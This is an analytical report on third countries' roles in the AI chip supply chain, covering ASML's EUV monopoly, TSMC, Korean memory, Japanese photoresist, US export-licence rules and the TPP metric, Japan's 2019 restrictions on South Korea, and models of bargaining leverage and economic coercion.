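# Third countries in the AI chip supply chain and unequal access to advanced hardware

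## How an AI chip is made and which countries take part

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run large artificial intelligence models, usually sold in a server with its own fast memory. American companies, led by Nvidia, design most of the leading chips, and China is building a rival industry around Huawei. Neither country makes the chips alone. Dutch machines print the circuits, Japanese firms supply many of the chemicals, South Korea provides most of the memory, and Taiwan manufactures most of the chips. A server may then pass through Singapore or Malaysia on its way to a data centre in the Gulf. In this report, a third country is any country other than the United States and China. Taiwan counts as one because it sets its own trade and export rules.

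Governments concentrate on hardware because it is the part of AI that they can count. Anyone who holds a trained model can copy the file for almost nothing, whereas chips come from a handful of factories. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call chips the "fundamental substrate" of AI development. They argue that tracking chips works better than searching for hidden data centres, because the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. Their subject is treaty verification, but the same reasoning applies to export licences. So does a weakness they point out, which is that developers may learn to split one training run across many modest sites that a government watching only for very large ones would miss. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, suggests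 that control over the bottlenecks may also give states and companies a structural power that does not come from military superiority. However, dependence does not turn into bargaining power by itself.

### From design to data centre

Nvidia's H200, announced in late 2023, illustrates the supply chain well. It is no longer Nvidia's best chip, but American regulators use it as their example in the rules for China, and its successors pass through much the same chain.

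Nvidia owns no chip factory. Its engineers describe the processor in code, and design software turns that description into a layout, which for the H200 contains 80 billion transistors. Nearly all the software that can do this for an advanced chip comes from Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, an American business with a German owner. The split between design and manufacturing is several decades old. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) describes how American firms moved to a "fabless" model, keeping the design work and leaving manufacturing to foundries, companies that make chips designed by others.

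The layout then goes onto a set of masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. A lithography machine projects each pattern onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The H200's finest layers require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells EUV machines. ASML and Nikon of Japan sell the previous generation, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. A foundry can expose the same layer several times with DUV machines to print some of the patterns that EUV prints in one pass, but this is slower and causes more defects. Chinese foundries have had to work this way. Other machines deposit thin films, etch them, clean the wafer and inspect it. Most of those come from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

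Foundries also need wafers, gases, chemicals and minerals. Two Japanese firms, Shin-Etsu and Sumco, lead the wafer market, and Japanese firms also dominate photoresist, the light-sensitive coating. Chinese companies supply almost all of the world's gallium and germanium, and the Stimson Center notes that Chinese germanium exports to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024. Qatar produces 34% of the world's helium, which foundries use to keep their processes cool and inert. The war in Iran forced Qatar to halt production in 2026, which affected advanced chipmakers in other countries.

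Fabrication takes about three months. The foundry builds up the chip layer by layer, and the cost of each chip depends largely on the yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work. The H200 is close to the largest size a lithography machine can expose at once, so a wafer holds only about sixty. Taiwan's TSMC makes the H200 and most other AI chips. In the third quarter of 2026 TSMC took 75% of the world's foundry revenue, up from 72% a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported in Lahiri's *What Is Going On with Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?* (2026). TrendForce, which defines the market slightly differently, put TSMC's share at a record 72.5% for the second quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). TSMC's lead over the other large foundries has widened quickly, according to TrendForce figures for the top five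 in Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026) and The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

| Foundry | Home | 2024 | 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Taiwan | 64.4% | 69.9% | 72.5% |
| Samsung | South Korea | 9.4% | 7.2% | 5.9% |
| SMIC | China | 5.7% | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| UMC | Taiwan | 5.2% | 4.4% | 3.9% |
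| GlobalFoundries | United States | 4.8% | 3.9% | 3.2% |

These are shares of revenue, so TSMC's high prices raise its share. They also cover all foundry-made chips, including those for phones and cars, so they understate the concentration in AI. According to the Stimson Center, about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the kind AI needs, are made in Taiwan.

Both powers are trying to reduce that number, so far with modest results. TSMC has committed $265 billion to manufacturing in the United States, and Lahiri notes that its Arizona site already produces Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, but in May 2026 the Stimson Center counted only one working plant there out of six planned. China's three largest foundries together held 8.5% of the world market in the second quarter of 2026, below their 2022 peak of about 9.7%. Tung Chen-yuan, Taiwan's representative in Singapore, drew that comparison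 from TrendForce's data in UDN's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026). He attributes the decline to China mostly adding capacity for older kinds of chip while the growth has come from advanced ones. The Chinese firms' sales are still rising, but more slowly than TSMC's.

A processor this fast spends much of its time waiting for data unless its memory sits right beside it. That memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked chips of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The H200 carries six such stacks. The established suppliers of HBM are SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, which also lead the DRAM market as a whole. In the third quarter of 2026 Samsung had 37.8% of all DRAM revenue, SK hynix 28.7% and Micron 20.6%, according to TrendForce data in UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026), so the two Korean companies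 held two-thirds of the market. The split for HBM alone is different, but no fourth company comes near these three in either market. The newest HBM stacks also need foundries, because they sit on a small logic chip. Samsung's foundry makes that chip for the company's own HBM4, the current generation, according to Evertiq.

In the packaging step, TSMC mounts the processor and its memory stacks side by side on a thin sheet of silicon with very fine wiring, then fixes the assembly to a base that connects it to a circuit board. It calls this process chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, or CoWoS. A finished processor can't be used until it is packaged. TSMC does most of the packaging for AI chips itself, and specialist firms such as ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States do the rest, along with much of the testing. Malaysia has a large industry that packages and tests simpler chips. The base has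 its own bottleneck, because one Japanese company, Ajinomoto, makes nearly all of the insulating film inside it. TSMC added CoWoS capacity during 2026, but Counterpoint still expects foundries to run close to full through 2027.

Server makers usually place H200s in groups of eight. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron assemble most AI servers, either for cloud companies or for brands such as Dell and Supermicro. They do this in Taiwan, but also in Mexico, Southeast Asia and the United States. The chip is then part of a heavy, expensive cabinet that a dealer can sell, store and resell.

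The last step is installing the chips in data centres, which depends less on precision engineering than on land, electricity, cooling and a fast network connection. The United States leads by a wide margin, with over 4,000 data centres according to a count cited by the Stimson Center. Many data centres hold ordinary servers and no AI chips, so the count is only a rough guide to who has computing power for AI. It does show that installation is spread across far more countries than the earlier steps, as only a few countries can make the chips.

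### Producers, transit points and hosts

A third country can take part in this chain as a producer, a transit point or a host. Producers, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, have firms that make something the chain needs. Transit points have traders, assemblers or warehouses that handle chips or servers on their way elsewhere; Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand are the usual examples. Hosts are countries where the chips stay and run, though the data centre's owner and the customers who rent its computing power over the network may be foreign. Southeast Asia, the Gulf states and Brazil all host chips.

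It is hard to tell from trade figures whether a country hosts AI chips or passes them on. An import record shows that a server entered Malaysia, but not whether it is still there. When Washington tightened its rules on sales to China in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of American AI chips, according to *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026). The article attributes most of the rise to new data centres selling computing time to Chinese customers, and some to smuggling into China.

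One country can also have several roles. Malaysia packages chips, forwards servers and hosts data centres, and a rule aimed at one of these activities may not affect the others. Some steps are much harder to replace than others, which directly affects how much a country can ask in return for its cooperation.

### Export licences

An export control is a law that requires a government licence before certain goods, software or know-how may go abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on AI chips. Its rules define an export as a shipment out of the United States, a re-export as a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another, and a transfer as a change of user or use within the same foreign country. American law can apply to all three. Under the foreign direct product rule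 and the de minimis rule, it also applies to many goods made abroad.

Whether a seller needs a licence depends partly on the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the most relevant here is Country Group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo. It has 22 members, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to a TechCrunch count cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's briefing, also lists poorer and less prominent members, including Haiti, Cambodia and the Central African Republic.

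The licence requirement for AI chips extends well beyond the D:5 countries. It covered about 40 countries until November 2026, when BIS issued a rule adding Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). A company also needs a licence, wherever it takes delivery, if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Frankfurt therefore needs one just as its head office does.

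A company that needs a licence may still get one, depending on the policy officials follow when they review its application. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the company shows a strong reason to approve, and few companies bother to apply. Under case-by-case review, they judge each application on its facts and may approve it.

On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of the H200 and comparable chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, the seller must certify, among other things, that the sale will not delay orders from American customers and that its total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States must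 also test the chips.

The change applies only to exports from the United States. Sending an H200 from Singapore to Shanghai is a re-export, so the presumption of denial still applies. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, so it must be shipped to the United States for testing before it can qualify.

Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new name covers the same technologies, and agencies do not have to revise earlier regulations. The "Super Intelligence semiconductors" in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) are therefore AI chips. Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*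 (2026) found some agencies still using "AI" on 6 December 2026.

### Total processing performance

To control chips by their power, BIS needs a way to measure it. Its first attempt, in October 2022, multiplied trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Companies objected that the industry had no agreed definition of an "operation". BIS conceded the point, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the measure with total processing performance, or TPP:

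TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these steps make up most of a neural network's computation. The formula includes a factor of two because manufacturers count each step as two operations. The bit length is the number of bits used to represent the numbers being multiplied.

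The H200 performs at most about 495 trillion multiply-accumulate steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or roughly 15,800. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but each number is half as long, so the score stays the same. The formula includes the bit length so that a manufacturer cannot lower a chip's score by quoting its speed on longer numbers. The H200's score is more than three times the 2023 rule's main threshold of 4,800, but it is below 21,000, the limit for case-by-case review under the January 2026 rule.

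TPP measures theoretical peak performance and leaves out memory, though slow memory can keep a fast processor well below that peak. The January rule therefore also limits how fast data can move between the processor and its memory. The limit is 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the H200's speed is 4,800.

Licence applicants add up the TPP of every chip in a shipment, according to the copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile last checked in August 2026, and BIS now applies the same kind of total to data centres. Its November 2026 rule requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that gives companies from D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 750 H200s, or some 95 eight-chip servers.

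## What makes a production step hard to replace

An export licence requirement only holds back a buyer who has no other supplier, and market share is a poor guide to whether one exists. A firm can supply most of a market because it is the cheapest, and if it stops selling, its customers can buy elsewhere for a little more. If no other firm can supply them, they may have to stop production.

In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan defines a step in the supply chain as a chokepoint if it has few substitutes, high barriers keep new firms out, and customers cannot easily innovate around it. Dylan ties these tests to low elasticity of demand, which means that buyers keep buying nearly as much when the price rises because they have no alternative.

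The tests do not account for time. A rich state can eventually replace most things, and a buyer with large stocks can wait. A supplier's position also depends on how long it would take to get a substitute, compared with how long the buyer's stocks will last.

### ASML's EUV machines

Only ASML makes EUV machines, which print with light of a 13.5-nanometre wavelength, against 193 nanometres for immersion DUV. The shorter wavelength can draw finer lines. Chip generations are also named in nanometres, though the number no longer matches any one feature on the chip. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026), in *ASML’s Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, see no current alternative to ASML for the five-nanometre generation and below, which includes the most advanced AI processors.

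EUV light is difficult to make. Inside the machine, a laser hits droplets of tin 50,000 times a second, striking each one twice. This heats the tin to about 220,000 degrees Celsius and turns it into a plasma that emits the light. The light source alone has more than 450,000 parts, according to Dylan, and only Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, can build it, with lasers from Trumpf of Germany.

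Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the beam has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors instead of passing through lenses. Zeiss of Germany is the only supplier of those mirrors, which have hundreds of layers, each nanometres thick. Gilli and colleagues write that if a mirror were as big as Germany, its surface could deviate by only a tenth of a millimetre.

The knowledge needed to keep ASML's lithography machines running is arguably harder to copy than their parts. The laser gives off heat and the mask shakes the machine as it accelerates, but neither can be allowed to disturb anything else during months of continuous running. Even passing traffic can push the machine out of tolerance. ASML and about 5,000 suppliers learned to manage this over decades of failures and repairs, and much of what they know is not in any blueprint. ASML keeps about 10,000 support engineers in its customers'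 factories, and each trains for close to a year before working on a machine alone. One of them detected a coming breakdown by feeling a slight warp in a cooling hose.

The cost keeps most newcomers out. EUV research is estimated to have cost tens of billions of dollars, and ASML's *2025 Annual Report* lists €4.7 billion in research and development spending for that year alone. ASML was also lucky. When the US Congress cut funding for EUV research in 1996, Intel set up a consortium to continue it. Tensions with Japan kept Nikon and Canon out, but ASML got in, and it later bought the leading American lithography firm. According to Dylan, this left ASML as the only lithography company with access to the American patents.

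Engineers have tried several ways around EUV. Nanoimprint, which Canon has backed for years, stamps the pattern onto the wafer, but nobody has made a durable stamp with such tiny features. Electron beams can write very fine patterns without a mask, but only point by point. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* concludes that this is far too slow for mass production and suits only niches such as making masks. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing are working on a different EUV source, based on a particle accelerator, which would not need the tin droplets. Gilli and colleagues think this kind of leap is China's most rational bet, because ASML's experience would count for less, but no such source is close to use in a factory.

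Copying has not worked so far either. Western media reported in December 2025 that former ASML engineers had helped a Chinese laboratory build an EUV prototype. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML it suspected that one of the company's EUV machines had reached China. ASML denied this, and no evidence is public. China is still trying to master the previous generation, immersion lithography. Its makers plan to build five immersion machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Information's reporting in CNews' *США принуждают главную мировую компанию в сфере микроэлектроники прекратить сотрудничать с Китаем* (2026), whereas ASML sold 300 new lithography machines of all types in 2025. In late 2024 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said the EUV ban would leave China's chip industry 10 to 15 years behind, according to TrendForce (2024). He had a commercial reason to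 call the existing ban effective, since ASML opposes further ones, but the slow progress on immersion machines also suggests that China is far behind.

### TSMC's fabrication plants

Samsung and Intel run the same kind of EUV machines as TSMC and also sell foundry services, so a chip designer could in principle use either instead. But a designer that switches has to rework its chip for the new foundry's process and may get fewer working chips from each wafer. The Stimson Center attributes TSMC's strength partly to its location in Taiwan, where more than 300 local companies cover design, masks, fabrication, packaging and testing. These companies are close enough together to solve problems jointly, and they have a steady supply of trained workers.

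TSMC's Arizona site suggests that replacing a production step can take years even when the firm with the know-how does the work itself. The company announced the site in 2020, and six years later only one plant was running there, though reportedly with high yields. The Trump administration wants domestic plants to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term. Taiwanese officials have called moving 40% of the island's chip capacity to the United States impossible.

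China has found a partial substitute for TSMC. SMIC, its largest foundry, makes Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor in a five-nanometre-class process, using repeated DUV exposures instead of EUV. The analysis firm TechInsights found serious yield problems with this method, according to Hardwareluxx's *Lithografie im Chipkrieg*. A state can accept low yields and high costs when it has no other supplier, but Nvidia has much less reason to accept them because it competes on price and volume. TSMC is therefore harder to replace for its American customers than for the Chinese firms that have already lost access to it.

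### South Korean memory

According to the US International Trade Commission (USITC), about ten companies made 80% of the world's DRAM memory chips in 1995, but by 2014 two Korean firms and one American firm had more than 90%. Those three, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, still took about 87% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so other firms have regained only a small share.

China's CXMT is the most ambitious of these. Its parent company listed in Shanghai in July 2026 and on the first day became the most valuable company on the mainland exchanges, at ¥78 trillion, according to Toyo Keizai's *フォトレジストに露光装置…中国の半導体サプライチェーン〈国産化総力戦〉で日本メーカーが迫られる踏み絵*. HBM starts with ordinary DRAM, but the maker then has to thin the chips, stack them and wire them together vertically, and one bad chip can ruin a whole stack.

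AI companies have kept buying memory despite steep price rises, so their demand is inelastic, at least in the short run. Contract prices for DRAM rose 170% in the year to the third quarter of 2025 because AI demand outran supply, according to Koh (2026), an economist at the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office, which monitors East Asian economies. But American companies can also buy from Micron, a domestic supplier, so South Korea does not have the sole control over this step that the Netherlands has over EUV. South Korean firms are also exposed to China. Koh notes that China and Hong Kong take around 60% of South Korea's chip exports, and that Samsung and SK hynix have a substantial share of their memory capacity in mainland China.

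### Japanese photoresist

Photoresist costs far less than a lithography machine, but a foundry cannot print a layer without it. Three Japanese companies, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR and Shin-Etsu, lead the market for EUV photoresist, and the first two are the strongest, according to FACTA's *シェアトップ／快進撃続く「東京応化工業」揺さぶるJSRの「MOR」* (2026). JSR has roughly a quarter of the overall photoresist market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chemical giant JSR expands to Taiwan for EUV photoresist production*, or as much as 30%, according to udn's *日本官方傳賣 JSR 股權 業界關注恐牽動半導體光阻液市場版圖*.

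Foundries rarely switch photoresist suppliers, because each new generation of chips needs a new formula and hundreds of rounds of testing. A resist must be sensitive to light and still leave sharp edges, and those aims partly conflict. It also releases molecules during exposure that can dirty the scanner's mirrors, so the foundry has to test it with the scanner and every step around it. Tokyo Ohka, the market leader, told the Taipei Times (2019) that developing a new resist takes up to two years. A newcomer would presumably need longer.

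Japanese firms have also bought or invested in some of their most likely challengers. JSR paid $514 million in 2021 for Inpria, which had developed a metal-oxide resist. In February 2026 Tokyo Ohka took a stake in Irresistible Materials (2026), a British company with another kind of EUV resist. Lam Research of the United States and Dongjin Semichem of South Korea are also working on alternatives. Shanghai Sinyang, the Chinese company that Toyo Keizai profiled, has so far sold only small amounts of resist for older kinds of chip, and the magazine sees no threat to the Japanese EUV suppliers for now.

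The Japanese government treats these firms as strategic. In 2024, a government-backed fund took JSR private in a deal worth about ¥909 billion, and FACTA names Mitsui Chemicals as the next owner. Japan is also strong in the steps around the resist. Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that coat wafers with EUV resist and develop it, and Lasertec has a near-monopoly on tools that inspect masks with EUV light.

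### Japan's 2019 restrictions on South Korea

In July 2019 Japan tightened its export rules on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers need: photoresist, hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans wafers, and fluorinated polyimide, a heat-resistant plastic. Exporters had been able to use one licence for many shipments, but from 4 July they had to apply for each contract separately, and officials could refuse. Japan cited national security, but most commentators saw the change as retaliation for a South Korean court ruling that ordered Japanese companies to compensate wartime forced labourers. South Korea complained to the World Trade Organization that September.

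Japan's restrictions were close to a natural experiment because they came suddenly and applied to one country and a few products. Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, measured their effect by comparing Japan's exports of the three chemicals to South Korea with its exports of related chemicals and its exports to other countries. They estimated that hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea in the third quarter of 2019 were 96.8% lower than they would otherwise have been (an effect of −3.44 on a logarithmic scale, since e^−3.44 − 1 = −0.968). To check that chance did not produce drops of that size, they repeated the calculation 1,000 times as if Japan had restricted some other product or destination. An earlier version of the paper put the fall at 87.9%, so the exact figure depends on the method, but it is very large either way.

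They found no clear fall for the other two chemicals, partly because the rules covered only a small part of each trade category. The restricted kinds of photoresist, mainly EUV resist, made up less than 1% of their category by weight.

*Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions* (Kim, 2024) uses South Korean customs records to show how buyers reacted to the restrictions. In the table, an import value of 1.00 is the monthly average for the 18 months before the restrictions.

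| Imports from Japan | Value in July 2019 | Average value, July 2019 to December 2020 | Japan's share of imports before | Japan's share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | 1.92 | 1.10 | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 1.09 | 0.83 | 44.6% | 39.9% |
| Hydrogen fluoride | 0.17 | 0.12 | 42.8% | 10.9% |

South Korean firms depended on Japan for nearly all their photoresist, so they rushed to stockpile it. They already bought more than half of their hydrogen fluoride elsewhere, and they shifted their purchases of it away from Japan. In Kim's model of a firm that can either stockpile or switch suppliers, the initial share bought from Japan was enough to predict which the firm would do. Market share matters here mainly as a sign of how few alternatives a buyer already has.

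Kim notes that Japan never banned a shipment and attributes the fall in hydrogen fluoride shipments to South Korean buyers' choices, but licence delays probably explain part of it. Japan did not let Stella Chemifa, one of the two main producers, ship liquid hydrogen fluoride to South Korea until November 2019, according to Asia Business Daily's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports*. For the four months before that, South Korean buyers could not get the Japanese product in liquid form.

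Some of the apparent replacement was also Japanese supply arriving by another route. Imports of photoresist from Belgium rose more than tenfold in value, from a very small base. Makioka and Zhang treat this as a successful substitution, but Kim points out that the Belgian supplier belonged to JSR, a Japanese company. Samsung bought six to ten months' worth there, while Japan's photoresist exports to Belgium rose. Hydrogen fluoride may have taken a similar route through the United States.

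South Korea did increase its output of the three chemicals, both at South Korean firms and at Japanese-owned plants in the country. In August 2019 the government announced 7.8 trillion won, about $6 billion, over seven years for strategic materials and other products. *Firm Responses to Export Controls* (Baek, Hayakawa and Park, 2026) studied listed South Korean firms that could make the restricted chemicals. They expanded their plants and sold more but did not spend more on research, which suggests that they made more of what they already knew how to make.

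The long-run results fit that finding. South Korea bought $12.5 million of hydrogen fluoride from Japan in 2021, less than a fifth of the 2018 figure. Its imports of Japanese photoresist, however, had passed their 2018 level by 2020, according to Asia Business Daily. The newspaper's *Dependence on SoBuJang Decreased* puts Japan's share of South Korean photoresist imports at 77.4% in 2022, down from 93.2% in 2018, though some of that decline may be due to resist that JSR made in Belgium. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) describes South Korea as having fostered its own industry to decouple from Japan, which is largely true of hydrogen fluoride but not of photoresist. Japan ended the restrictions in 2023.

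### Machines that need their maker

Chinese chipmakers have also stockpiled lithography machines, spending more than $13 billion on DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The memory makers CXMT and YMTC now have enough machines for three years of expansion, so a ban on new sales might not slow them until about 2029.

Chipmaking machines, unlike chemicals, still depend on their maker after delivery. A scanner needs calibration, spare parts and software updates. ASML (2026) reported that service and upgrades for installed machines brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its sales. The MATCH Act, a bill that neither chamber of the US Congress had passed by mid-October 2026, targets this dependence. As introduced, it would have ended both the sale and the servicing of immersion machines in China.

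It is much less certain how quickly an end to servicing would hurt Chinese fabs. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that their yields would degrade within 12 to 18 months, but gives no source for the figure. According to TrendForce, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expects a sharp decline within a year, citing unnamed sources. It adds that ASML's machines typically need maintenance from the company about every six months.

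Lithos Graphien, a pseudonymous author with decades in the industry, wrote in *Lithography* in 2024 that immersion scanners often run for months without maintenance and much longer before they need a spare part, though without parts each one eventually becomes an "idle boat anchor". Hardwareluxx counts about 343 ASML immersion scanners in China and does not expect them to stop immediately, because the fabs already have trained staff and stocks of parts. Independent engineers, some of them former lithography specialists, already install upgrades on older machines there, according to Tom's Hardware.

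SMIC is the closest thing to a test. The United States has barred its own toolmakers from servicing advanced Chinese fabs since October 2022, so SMIC's engineers do some of that work themselves. In early 2025 they had problems during annual maintenance, and yields fell for more than a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's premier chipmaker SMIC faces chip yield woes*. SMIC expected the problems to reduce output in the following quarter too. Yet it went on to make five-nanometre-class chips under the same ban. The test is imperfect because Dutch and Japanese firms could still service their own equipment. McGuire (2025) told Congress that this allied servicing helps China keep its advanced machines running.

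The 12-to-18-month figure is therefore most believable for the most advanced lines, where small alignment errors add up over repeated exposures and spoil more chips. Fabs that make older types of chips tolerate larger errors and could probably run for much longer, especially if they strip some scanners for parts.

If ASML stopped servicing its machines in China, Chinese firms could also learn to maintain them themselves. They would have to take the machines apart, hire ASML's former staff and collect operating data that ASML now handles. Fouquet gave this risk as a reason for ASML to keep doing the maintenance. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, estimated that a full servicing ban could also cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15%. That is much more than the $1 billion to $1.5 billion usually cited for its service revenue in China, so his estimate presumably includes machines that Chinese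 customers would no longer buy.

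## When an indispensable producer has bargaining power

Chipmakers would need years to replace ASML's EUV machines, so the Netherlands might seem able to demand a lot in return for its cooperation. Several people have proposed strategies based on that idea. In *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, Leicht advises advanced economies other than the United States and China to find a bottleneck in AI and build their economic and foreign policy around it. According to Dylan, former British prime minister Rishi Sunak has suggested an "ASML strategy" of occupying chokepoints.

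Such a strategy is meant to give a country leverage, the ability to change another state's decision because that state depends on something the country controls. Leverage is different from profit, since ASML could double its prices without the Dutch government gaining any say over American policy.

### The conditions for leverage

Suppose a powerful state demands that a producing country stop selling a machine to a rival, and the producing country threatens to cut off the powerful state's own supply unless it drops the demand. If the powerful state cannot buy the machine elsewhere, and a cut-off would harm it more than backing down, it should back down.

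Dylan sets three conditions for an indispensable producer to have bargaining power over a powerful state. The state must have no easy substitute for the input, and it must lose more from a cut-off than the producer does. The producer must also be able to withstand retaliation for as long as the dispute lasts, whether in the same supply chain or in another area, such as finance or defence.

Dylan states the conditions in words, but simple inequalities make it easier to see how they interact. They use six quantities:

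- a: the powerful state's loss per month of the cut-off, after it has bought whatever substitutes it can
- b: the producer's own loss per month, mostly from lost sales
- r: the producer's extra loss per month from retaliation
- T: the number of months until the powerful state has a full replacement
- G: what the powerful state would lose by dropping its demand
- H: what the producer would lose by accepting the demand

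The conditions are then:

Replacement: a × T > G

Losses: a > b

Retaliation: (b + r) × (G ÷ a) < H

The retaliation inequality depends on which side gives in first. The powerful state does better to concede once its losses reach G, which takes G ÷ a months. To hold out that long, the producer must lose less than H from missed sales and retaliation combined.

Comparing monthly losses alone is enough to predict the outcome only if both sides have the same amount at stake (G = H) and nobody retaliates, because the retaliation inequality then reduces to b < a. Otherwise, the side that loses less each month may still give in first.

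Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that dropping the demand would cost the powerful state €12 billion and accepting it would cost the producer €10 billion. A cut-off would cost the state €3 billion a month and the producer €1 billion a month.

| Situation | Powerful state can hold out for | Producer can hold out for | Who gives in |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retaliation | 12 ÷ 3 = 4 months | 10 ÷ 1 = 10 months | Powerful state |
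| The powerful state has three months' stock | 3 + 4 = 7 months | 10 months | Powerful state |
| Substitutes remove two-thirds of its loss | 12 ÷ 1 = 12 months | 10 months | Producer |
| Retaliation costs the producer €2 billion a month | 4 months | 10 ÷ 3 = 3.3 months | Producer |

If the powerful state retaliates, the producer gives in, even though the cut-off itself still harms the powerful state three times as much as it harms the producer, and the powerful state still has no substitute. If the producer's government can foresee this, it will not threaten a cut-off.

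Real governments know these quantities only roughly, which leaves some room for bluffing. They also have to act through companies. The blogger guywj, in *The Limits of Leverage*, points out that ASML keeps its technical lead partly by exchanging data with its best customers, so cutting one off would also damage ASML. European governments also have little practice persuading a private company to give up sales for foreign policy reasons.

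### Theories of economic coercion

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that trade can benefit both sides and still leave one much more dependent than the other. He was studying how Nazi Germany had arranged its trade to gain power over its neighbours.

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, extended the idea from pairs of countries to networks. Companies route their business through a few hubs for efficiency, and each new user tends to make a hub more attractive to the next, so the hubs become very hard to avoid. A government that controls a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponised interdependence as a bargaining advantage that an actor gains from its position in the network.

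According to Farrell and Newman, a state can use a hub to cut another country off from a network only if it has legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that let it exercise that authority. The United States and its allies could together cut a country off from SWIFT, the Belgian service that carries messages between the world's banks. The United States had no comparable way to cut a country off from the internet, although many of the internet's hubs were American.

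ASML is a hub in this sense, and Dutch law covers its exports. American law also covers many of them because the machines contain American technology.

Susan Strange's idea of structural power helps explain why the United States has more say than the Netherlands. She defined it as the power to decide how things are done and to shape the frameworks within which states and companies deal with each other. She argued that information-rich occupations give more of this power because they determine what others can make. Farrell and Newman build on her work, and Dylan applies it to chips. American firms lead in chip design, and the Dutch company ASML depends on the United States at many points. It makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, and its team in San Jose, California, develops the tools that find defects at EUV scale. Washington could therefore respond to a Dutch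 cut-off within the same supply chain before turning to trade or defence.

Economists have modelled these relationships more formally. In the model by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, a hegemon, a state such as the United States or China, demands something costly from a foreign firm or government and threatens to withhold its inputs. The target complies if that costs less than losing access. The most the hegemon can demand is therefore the value the target would lose without the inputs, which the model measures in logarithms:

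Power = log V(with access) − log V(without access)

This loss depends heavily on the hegemon's market share. Suppose the hegemon controls a share ω of the foreign goods that a country buys in some sector. If it withholds them, the price of that whole group of foreign goods rises by a factor of

(1 ÷ (1 − ω)) ^ (1 ÷ (σ − 1))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution, which is high when buyers can easily switch between suppliers. Clayton and colleagues use σ = 6 for goods and about 1.78 for financial services, which are much harder to replace. Their formula gives these price increases:

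| Share the hegemon controls | Goods (σ = 6) | Financial services (σ = 1.78) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.15 times | 2.4 times |
| 85% | 1.46 times | 11 times |
| 95% | 1.82 times | 47 times |
| Approaching 100% | No upper limit | No upper limit |

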